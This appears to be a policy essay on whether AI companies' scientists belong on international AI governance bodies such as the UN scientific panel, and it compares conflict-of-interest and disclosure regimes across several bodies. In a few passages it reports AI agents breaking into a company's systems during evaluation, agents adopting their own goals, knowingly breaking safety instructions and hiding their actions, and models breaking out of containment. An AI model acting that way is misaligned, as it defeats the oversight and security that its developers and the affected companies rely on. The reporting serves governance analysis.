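Her confidentiality agreement creates a separate difficulty. Relying on published studies, the panel might draft a sentence saying that AI speeds up research at leading companies by about 20 percent, when she knows that her employer's internal figure is much higher. If she says only that the estimate looks low, her colleagues have to trust her or ignore her. If she stays silent, her presence on the panel may make the wrong figure more believable, because readers may assume that an insider would have objected to a serious mistake.

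Her colleagues also cannot infer bad news from her silence, because the agreement gives her an innocent reason to stay quiet on almost every subject.

A company scientist can still contribute knowledge that is not secret, such as how engineers usually run a test, which published scores look too good, and what a panel should ask a company for. Much of that knowledge comes from doing the work and is hard to get from documents. She is therefore more useful for judging evidence than for supplying facts her employer has kept private.

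### Should a body appoint people with conflicts?

The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, defends appointing some experts who have conflicts of interest. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (January 2026) states that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts, and that those positions may bring the insight a study needs. A conflict that is unacceptable on one panel may therefore be "quite acceptable - and even desirable" on another, so the network judges each case separately instead of applying fixed rules.

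Its procedure for checking conflicts of interest is weaker than its argument. The academy that nominates a candidate works through a checklist, which covers, for example, whether the candidate's organisation could profit from the panel's conclusions, but the academy does not have to send the answers to the network. Candidates then sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. Candidates are poor judges of their own conflicts, and so are academies that want their candidates appointed.

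A few members with conflicts of interest may not shift a large panel's conclusions much. If 40 people averaged their estimates on a scale from 0 to 1, and four of them skewed theirs by 0.2 in industry's favour, the average would shift by only 0.02. But panels divide up the writing. If two of the four were in a group of five that drafted the passage on frontier models, that group's average would shift by 0.08, and members from other fields might accept its draft without much argument.

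In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties opposed letting people with industry ties onto the European Union's scientific panel on AI. It argued that officials could not realistically manage the conflicts of interest, because AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics. It also expected companies to challenge enforcement decisions in court if the panel was not impartial, as had happened in a pharmaceuticals case. A company might then get a decision overturned because the regulator had listened to industry's own experts.

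The legal risk is much smaller for a body that only writes assessments. The point about funding applies to all types of bodies, but it also weakens the case for banning company employees, because such a ban would still admit a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's computing power.

Employers also gain from the appointment. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described officials deferring to well-known industry engineers, and a place on a UN panel would add to that deference. The employer also has someone who knows the other members and how they think, even if she never passes on a confidential draft.

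### Forty members, four from big technology companies

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, both when nominated and on a continuing basis once appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution bars employees of the UN system from membership but not employees of AI companies. It does not require the declarations to be made public, or members to withdraw from work on subjects where they have a conflict of interest.

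That gap is surprising, since most governments wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, as Tony Oweke recalls in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes that developing and rich countries fought over how much influence governments should have. They could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution.

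At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and its counterpart for biodiversity, all member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest. The AI panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their panel's rules, which would also apply to them.

More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. Guterres explained in *Statement by the Secretary-General* that the UN's telecommunication agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the 40 he recommended. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*.

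Four members, whose biographies appear in the UN's *Panel Members*, work mainly for large American technology companies. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind. Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, where he works on the alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI. Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, a business software company, and a professor at Stanford.

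Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and of the four biographies, only Nickel's mentions frontier AI. Having company employees on the panel therefore hurts its credibility without giving it much first-hand knowledge of the most capable unreleased models. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so it might have had little use for unpublished facts anyway. Oweke doubts that governments can protect the panel from big technology companies while four of its members work for such companies, and notes that some of those companies face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

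Counting only American companies understates the commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that develops its own AI models. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing, a Spanish company, and several other members run or helped found smaller firms. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a Chinese research laboratory. Without a published declaration, outsiders cannot tell whether he still has a financial interest in Alibaba. States can also be a source of conflicts of interest. Ukraine, which abstained in the vote, raised a concern about an expert Russia had nominated.

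### The July report and its critics

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. It had met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report states that it reflects a broad consensus and that no member has to endorse every point.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden responded within days in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. They found no published declarations of members' interests and no account of how the panel manages them. The panel's report named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions. The researchers called this a failure to demonstrate independence but did not claim to have found capture.

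The critics also objected to the panel's evidence. The panel had warned that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. But the critics argued that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities relied heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them, and that it did not explain how it had corrected for this.

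*Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the personal blog flyingpenguin, traces a box in the report on dangerous cyber capabilities to three sources, which the panel's reference list confirms. Two are Anthropic web pages about its Mythos model, and the third is a post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and took part in Anthropic's early access programme. Mozilla could check for itself whether the flaws the model reported in Firefox were real, so its post is better evidence than the blog suggests, but it covers only Mozilla's own software.

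Anthropic has no employee on the panel, so removing the four company scientists would not have changed any of these sources. A company can shape an assessment just by publishing the only data on a subject. The remedy is a method for weighing sources, such as marking which results an outsider has reproduced.

Tucker and colleagues also asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk got so much more space than the everyday harms of existing systems. They noted that this emphasis matched the research interests of some prominent members, though they did not question those members' integrity. People outside companies can have such interests too. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair, is a professor in Montreal and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation. A declaration limited to company shares would miss interests of that kind.

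The critics proposed that the panel publish its method, its members' interests and any disagreements, and set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules for withdrawal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, and the UN to separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in an office with its own policy agenda. They disclosed that one of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

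### After July

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's first thematic brief, announced on 21 September in the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), covered this incident. The panel concluded that OpenAI's case showed neglect of basic cybersecurity. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

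These findings are unwelcome to the industry, and four company scientists on the panel did not prevent them. That is some evidence of independence, but the test was fairly easy. The Google and Meta employees had little to lose because their companies compete with OpenAI, though the Microsoft employee had more because Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI. A similar finding about Google or Meta would be stronger evidence.

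Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They thought the brief treated a company's carelessness as a technical puzzle about machines and gave too little attention to making companies legally liable. In their view, stories about startling AI behaviour also advertise how powerful the models are.

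If they are right, a company might not mind an alarming assessment, and a body could not assume that every warning from a company scientist goes against the company's interest. But it would be hard to attribute the brief's emphasis to the four employees. Bengio, a co-chair, has warned about loss of control for years, and the panel may have found his argument convincing. Without a record of who drafted what, outsiders can't distinguish industry's influence from his.

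The dispute over money has also continued. On 25 September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the UN had acknowledged conflicts after Byline Times, a British news outlet, investigated the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Membership rules would not address conflicts that come from donors.

The panel's general position, set out in the UN's *FAQ*, is that disclosure and service in a personal capacity safeguard its impartiality, and that its findings need no UN approval. The *FAQ* predates the criticism. If the panel has since answered the Umeå researchers or adopted its own rules on withdrawal, it has not widely publicized this. In October the same researchers still listed "structural opacity" among their complaints about the panel.

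### How other bodies treat conflicts

A body can ask experts to declare their interests, publish the declarations, make experts withdraw from particular work, or refuse to appoint them. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, does all four. WHO and the IPCC give themselves more discretion.

| Body | Who can see a member's declared interests | Can an employee of an affected company be a member? |
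|---|---|---|
| EMA | Anyone, in a searchable database | No |
| WHO expert groups | The public, around the time of a meeting or report | WHO decides, and can exclude an expert from part or all of the work |
| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | Yes, unless the committee finds a conflict that cannot be resolved |
| EU scientific panel on AI | Anyone | No, and contractors are also excluded |
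| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN, which has not published the declarations | Yes |

The IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules cover its leadership and the authors responsible for report content. The test is whether a conflict could lead a reasonable person to question or dismiss the IPCC's work (IPCC, 2024). A potential conflict does not automatically count as a real one, because people declare it so that others can judge. This gives authors a fair hearing, but the public cannot see the committee's evidence and has to trust its decision.

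The differences partly reflect what each body does. An EMA committee decides on one company's drug, so the stake is large and easy to identify, and there are usually enough academic doctors to replace anyone with a conflict. The IPCC summarises thousands of published studies, and no single author or company has much control over the result. The UN's AI panel also summarises research, but like the EMA it deals with a handful of companies. This is a reason for it to have stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the IPCC, even though it makes no decisions about those companies.

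Withdrawal over conflicts of interest would be awkward on this panel. Its July report compares models that anyone can download with models kept on companies' own servers, and rates how well developers of each can prevent misuse. A member whose employer releases downloadable models could reasonably withdraw from discussing that passage. But a strict rule would also exclude her from the passages on testing, market concentration and AI agents, leaving her little to do.

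The European Medicines Agency (EMA) can hear someone with a conflict of interest as an expert witness, who gives information and answers questions but takes no part in the deliberation. The UN panel could hear company scientists in a similar way, since its founding resolution allows it to consult outside experts informally. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have already commented as outside reviewers on another international assessment of AI safety. Before the UN panel was created, Oxford researchers proposed a separate industry council for it.

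The EU panel will show how much a body loses by excluding company employees. The Commission appointed its members in June 2026. They have since contributed questions that the EU's AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies must say, for instance, how often their models have broken out of containment and what changes they made as a result. Independent scientists evidently know enough to ask good questions. The companies' replies will make it clearer whether the scientists also know enough to spot an evasive answer.

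### Engineers and the ozone layer

The best-known argument for using company experts comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These were mainly CFCs, used in refrigerators, foams and solvents, and halons, used to put out fires. The treaty requires governments to review its controls at least every four years, based on expert assessments. One group of experts, now called the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, judges which substitutes are ready and what they cost, and governments set the deadlines. Many members of the panel's specialist committees have worked for companies that made or used the chemicals, and their employers have often paid for their time.

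The first technology assessment, in 1989, concluded that countries could cut their use of the main CFCs by at least 95 percent by 2000. In 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for industrialised countries up to the start of 1996. Those countries largely met it, with exemptions for a few uses such as asthma inhalers. So the engineers supported a near-complete phase-out early on, even though a sceptic might have expected them to exaggerate the difficulty. However, they underestimated how quickly industrialised countries could do it.

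Many of their employers stood to gain from replacing CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. Electronics companies used CFC solvents to clean circuit boards, and some saved money by switching to other cleaners or soldering without cleaning. Companies with working substitutes wanted the panel to know about them, and the panel's approval helped to sell them. Fire-protection specialists showed that users released much of their halon in tests and training, so users could cut emissions without making buildings less safe.

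Substitutes are also easy to check. An engineer from another company can test a new solvent by cleaning a circuit board with it, which limits how far a committee member can exaggerate. The committees drew on companies that used the chemicals as well as those that made them, and buyers had little reason to protect a supplier's old product. Repeated assessments let governments correct estimates that had been too conservative.

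The record is worse where these conditions were missing. Some growers who fumigated soil with methyl bromide thought the alternatives were more expensive or less effective, and governments kept granting them exemptions for more than a decade after the 2005 deadline for industrialised countries. The experts who assessed the exemption requests could not rely on growers to volunteer favourable evidence about the alternatives.

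Companies' enthusiasm for substitutes also caused trouble. Several of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, notably HFCs, are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to phase those down too. The experts had determined whether the new chemicals would work, but companies selling substitutes had little reason to dwell on the chemicals' other effects. Governments tightened the panel's rules on disclosure and conflicts of interest in 2012, more than 20 years after the first assessment.

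It is hard to tell how much the panels contributed to the treaty's success. The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it and paid poorer countries to make the change, and DuPont made its announcement before the first technology assessment. The panels probably helped governments set tighter deadlines with more confidence, but there is no similar treaty without such panels for comparison.

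Frontier developers are in a different position, because no company sells a harmless substitute for a frontier model. The nearest equivalent is a safeguard, such as a method of monitoring AI agents. If a panel had to judge whether such a method was ready for general use, a company that already used it would gain from a favorable judgment, and its rivals would have reason to point out the flaws. Outsiders could also test the method on a model that anyone can download. But no company has a comparable reason to volunteer evidence about how dangerous the newest models are, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests of those models.

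## Information obtained by duty instead of by invitation

A government can order a company to hand over evidence that the company has no reason to volunteer. States could therefore keep frontier developers out of an international body and still learn about their models. Each state would legally require developers under its jurisdiction to report information, let officials test their models, or admit evaluators, and would then pass the results to the body.

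### Reporting, testing and inspection

A reporting duty requires a developer to give the authorities specified facts by a deadline, such as the details of a serious incident within 15 days. It makes information more timely and more complete. Missing the deadline breaks the law, whereas a developer under no such duty may have innocent reasons for staying silent. But the developer still writes the report, and officials can't check it without another source of information.

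Access for testing lets officials or approved outsiders run their own tests on a model. They can check claims about its behaviour and choose tests relevant to their question, but they learn much less about the company. An institute could test a model for a month without finding out how many incidents the developer had last year or how much AI is speeding up its research.

Inspection lets outsiders read a developer's records and question its staff. It gives the most complete information, because inspectors see documents that the company did not write for them and can follow up on surprising answers. It is also slow. METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, although inspectors based permanently at a company could report sooner.

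These duties don't work without penalties. Suppose a developer would gain 10 million dollars by leaving a bad result out of a report, and the authorities check one report in five. If the developer cares only about money, the fine has to exceed 50 million dollars to deter the omission. California's law on frontier AI caps fines at 1 million dollars per violation. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that gives the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million euros.

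### What exists in late 2026

| Arrangement | Kind of duty | Binding? | Who sees the results | May another state see them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the American and British institutes | Testing | No | The institute and the developer, plus whatever they publish | If the governments and the developer agree |
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Testing | Not in law | Federal security agencies and the developer | Unclear |
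| EU AI Act | Reporting, with testing on demand | Yes | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes national authorities | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's frontier AI law | Reporting | Yes | The state's emergency office, which may inform the federal government | The law makes no provision for it |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Reporting | No | The public, with more detail for "trusted actors" | If the company trusts it |
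| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | All three | It would be | Regulators, independent evaluators or both | It would depend on the law |

Several governments have set up institutes that employ their own technical staff to study AI safety. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Canada had one by August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024). The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. It first made agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, then added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

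These agreements leave much to the two sides' discretion. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier ones did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The American and British institutes published joint results on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, but they were not obliged to. The institutes' international network is looser. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, its members tested a Meta model that anyone could download, so they did not have to share confidential results.

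President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together, so the review can come well before the public release.

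The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that greatly sped up AI research but was unremarkable at hacking might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service also sees possible gaps if major developers decline to take part or 30 days is too short.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, but taking part may not feel optional. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

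The European Union's AI Act has the strongest duties now in force, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will meet the threshold for "systemic risk", and must report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for incident reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The Commission can also demand documents and test a model itself.

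The EU AI Act mostly covers models that a company puts on the European market, and leaves out many uses inside the company. California's law does better on internal use because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in such use.

In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, voluntarily promised to publish how they manage severe risks. They also promised to share anything too sensitive to publish with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Its signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

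Dario Amodei's November plan would replace voluntary promises with law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that risk assessments would be due whenever a developer began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Evaluators based inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) compares this arrangement to bank supervision.

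Anthropic had already published a framework covering who picks the evaluators. Every developer would hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from shopping for the most lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. None of this is law, and although Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia whom Stanton interviewed, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation they pass.

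### Results at the border

A state that has obtained information may be unwilling or legally unable to pass it on. Britain faced this problem in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". A Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), adds that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

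By 11 October the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain is a close American ally with one of the best testing institutes in the world, yet it lost early access for about two weeks without any change in the law. Most members of a 50-state body would have less influence in Washington than Britain does.

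Secrecy rules could prevent even friendly governments from sharing test results. Because the American benchmark is classified, officials may be unable to tell a foreign government how a model scored. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments at all.

The EU has a clearer rule. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to protect it. But the provision doesn't cover international organisations, so a body's secretariat would probably need its own agreement.

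Bank supervisors offer a precedent. The authorities that oversee a large international bank meet regularly in "supervisory colleges" to share confidential findings. Membership usually goes to countries where the bank does a lot of business. With the same rule, a college for a frontier developer could easily leave out most members of an intergovernmental AI safety body.

Governments can also get around secrecy by publishing pooled data. From 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual summary of incidents, without company names, that any government can read. But because there are only about five frontier developers, readers may often be able to guess which company was involved.

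Emergencies may need a separate channel. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline gets an urgent warning across a border quickly, but only between the two governments it connects.

If nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, a body that relies on mandatory disclosure may depend on two governments for most of its information. Those governments have their own reasons to present their companies' models as safe. The EU's law reduces that dependence because it applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

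### Do duties make seats unnecessary?

Duties to disclose work best for establishing facts about one company. A developer gains much less by slanting a claim that someone can check, as the theory of verifiable disclosure predicts. METR could show how incomplete Anthropic's public statement about its speed-up was because METR had read the private figures. An Anthropic employee with a seat in an international body would probably have had to keep those figures secret.

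Duties also apply to companies that would never ask for a seat. Just Security similarly argues that the voluntary American framework cannot bind a developer that does not want to be bound.

But officials can only require information they know to ask for. The EU presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model. A developer can calculate that number before training starts, so the rule avoids the problem with "will exceed" in the invented notification standard. Officials can learn little from it about how far AI is accelerating AI research, which was not a prominent worry when the EU wrote the rule in 2023. People inside the companies were likely to notice that acceleration first.

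Lawmakers can partly solve this by giving regulators a general power to ask questions, but someone still has to think of good ones, as the EU's scientific panel did for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Raw information also needs explaining. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the evaluators read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its risk report and a draft of an internal review, and they still needed answers to more than two dozen questions. If specialists needed that much help with one section of one company's report, a small delegation could do little with a file of unexplained test results.

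This makes contact with company staff necessary, but the company does not need a seat on the body. An engineer who answers an evaluator's questions has no right to propose text or attend the debate, and the law can punish false answers. The evaluator must then explain the findings to the body, so the body depends on the evaluator's judgement. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up varied widely with the method, and a body that heard only from METR might not learn what the company's scientists thought was wrong with the estimate.

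Companies can also comply narrowly. If a law requires reports of "serious incidents", a developer's lawyers will read "serious" in whatever way suits their client. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues, in its review of a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, that whether rules can be enforced depends on how precisely they define their terms. Inspection helps because inspectors can look at the cases a company decided not to report.

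Staffing is a harder problem than cost. Examining five developers as METR examined Anthropic would take 12 or 13 full-time people. A rich country can easily afford that, but few people can do this work, and the developers employ many of them. The British institute's early leaders included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI. They brought knowledge that the government lacked, but may also have brought some of the companies' assumptions. Staff who hope to return to a company may also hesitate to offend it. Cohen wants more "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies".

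Regulators with access to information do not always act on it, either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, a US Federal Reserve review found that the Fed's supervisors had spotted some of the bank's weaknesses but had not done enough to make it fix them. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release but could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that CAISI's capacity to keep up would limit the rule's strength.

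OpenAI's proposal also points to the main weakness in the claim that duties to provide information replace seats for developers, which is that the companies help write those duties. The White House went over its framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The preview left out most developers of open-source models, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A test designed around the needs of companies that run models on their own servers could be hard for their open-source competitors to pass.

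A column in Semafor argues that there is little to hide yet, because officials are still working out how to evaluate such models. That may be true, but a government still choosing its methods is especially open to suggestions from the companies it consults.

Excluding developers from an international body would therefore not stop them from influencing its evidence, because they would already have helped their home governments decide what to collect and how to test it. Outsiders might find that influence harder to see than an observer's. Codex publishes its drafts and many of industry's comments on them, whereas the White House had still not published its framework by mid-October.

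## Which seat for which task in a body on frontier AI

Banks, food companies and domain name firms have all influenced international rules, but with very different rights in the three bodies the table compares. The last row matters because a body with open records will yield more evidence of industry influence than one with closed records.

| | Banks at the FATF | Food industry at Codex | Domain name firms at ICANN |
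|---|---|---|---|
| Rights | Comment on drafts, attend forums, help with guidance if invited | Associations receive papers, speak, propose text and join drafting groups; company staff can sit on national delegations | Speak, draft and vote; four of the 20 councillors can block a policy |
| Evidence on capture | The FATF loosened its card rule but refused other requests, and the new standard still requires more of banks than the old one | Industry far outnumbered health groups; it gained on packaging and lost on sugar | Firms used their veto, but the most doubtful decision, on .org prices, bypassed their council |
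| Evidence on information quality | Banks corrected technical errors, gave few figures on cost and had little reason to report harm to charities | Useful laboratory methods, but also a company-funded report whose authors declared no conflict | Verisign's warning about name collisions held up because others had data to test it |
| Strength of the evidence | Weak, because the replies are secret | Moderate: much of the record is public, but causes are hard to prove | Good on who did what, weak on whether voting makes advice worse |

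Firms without a vote still got changes they wanted at the FATF, and probably at Codex. Firms could stop a proposal by themselves only at ICANN, where they had a vote. The three bodies also differ in subject and membership, so these cases can't prove that the vote explains the difference.

The cases are more consistent on information. Firms gave officials useful facts when someone else could check those facts, as with German banking law or the traffic samples from root servers. Banks' claims about cost, which nobody could check, were much less useful.

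### How far the lessons carry over

There are thousands of food companies, so Codex can require them to speak through associations. There are only about five frontier AI developers, so a body could hear each one for two hours and finish in two days. It should hear them separately, because an association's joint answer would hide their disagreements. But the small number also gives each developer leverage that no single bank has at the FATF. If one developer withdraws, the body may lose its only first-hand evidence on that company's models, whereas the FATF loses almost nothing when one bank ignores a consultation.

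Frontier developers also have unusually close ties to their home governments, through which they can get their wording proposed without holding a seat. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites UN panel figures showing that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 percent. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the White House has set up a task force to carry out its accord with six companies, and may let industry leaders create their own self-regulatory organisation for safety standards.

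Secrecy is harder to handle in a body on frontier AI than at Codex, where members can see most of what matters. A developer's unpublished test results might show an attacker what a model can do. The body therefore can't publish everything, but it can publish companies' requests, since a request for a higher threshold wouldn't help an attacker.

The older bodies are also slow. The FATF took 16 months to get from the first draft of its payments rule to adoption. The UN panel estimated in July that the length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow five- to sixteen-fold in 16 months, so a capability threshold could be out of date before states adopted it.

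Rival developers differ on how strict the rules for them should be. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block the release of a dangerous model. Google wants developers to certify themselves to a body that industry funds and the government supervises. OpenAI would strengthen the existing federal testing centre but does not address whether it could stop a release. Meta rejects review before release and instead offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Microsoft's proposals, from 2023, include advance notification of large training runs, which is close to the first duty in the invented standard.

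A body could use these differences. If it asked whether 60 days' notice was feasible, Microsoft would find it awkward to say no, and the others would have to explain why their situation was different. But companies that disagree about who should review models may still agree on details. All five would probably gain from a higher notification threshold and a wider exemption for sensitive information, so their agreement on those changes would be weak evidence that the changes are sound.

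Antitrust law makes joint advice riskier still. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they point to 12 September, when Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

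Whether or not the suit succeeds, American courts have long treated these two kinds of cooperation differently. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a private standards body, the National Fire Protection Association, with new members and voted down approval of plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the manufacturers did not have the legal protection that companies have when they petition a government.

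Developers are therefore probably safer sending separate submissions to governments than agreeing on standards among themselves, though it is less clear whether the protection covers petitions to an international body. Under the hypothetical standard, a company's notice that it will start training in 60 days would be valuable to its competitors, so it should go only to the secretariat.

### What companies and scholars propose

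The heads of three frontier developers presented their ideas to world leaders at a closed lunch during the G7 summit in Évian, France, on 17 June 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). He expanded on the idea in the Financial Times two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would include governments, independent technical experts and others, and would act as a "governance mechanism over the labs". Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology.

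This outline gives companies no vote. Its offer of access gives a reason to join that no older body could match. But the access would be to the companies' own products, so the forum would depend on the firms it supervised for its main means of enforcement. The outline also does not settle what rights the "others" would have.

Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States. Amodei wanted its members to cooperate on access to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China, according to a source cited in PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). A month earlier, OpenAI had supported an American-led body with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026).

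A coalition of allies could start quickly, and its members could share secrets that they could not share with all 193 UN member states. The FATF began as a small group and now reaches most of the world. But if the rules did not bind Chinese developers, American ones could always object that a strict clause would put them behind their Chinese competitors. The companies were also suggesting which governments should write their rules, which is a more powerful form of agenda-setting than any available to a Codex observer.

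Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, saying after the pitch that the countries were "coalescing". In July, Lehane presented American state and federal rules as the groundwork for a global framework in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026). If those rules do become the groundwork, companies will have done much of their lobbying before an international body begins drafting.

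Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the offer if governments and civil society help write the standards and the standards are enforceable. It cites the FATF and the Basel Committee as models. Neither has companies as members, so these precedents support consulting developers more than sharing authority with them. Brookings lists Google and Meta among its donors, though its conditions go beyond what the executives had asked for.

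Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea grew out of an essay Hassabis published in July (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). He based his proposal on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The new authority would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but its enforcement powers are undecided (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

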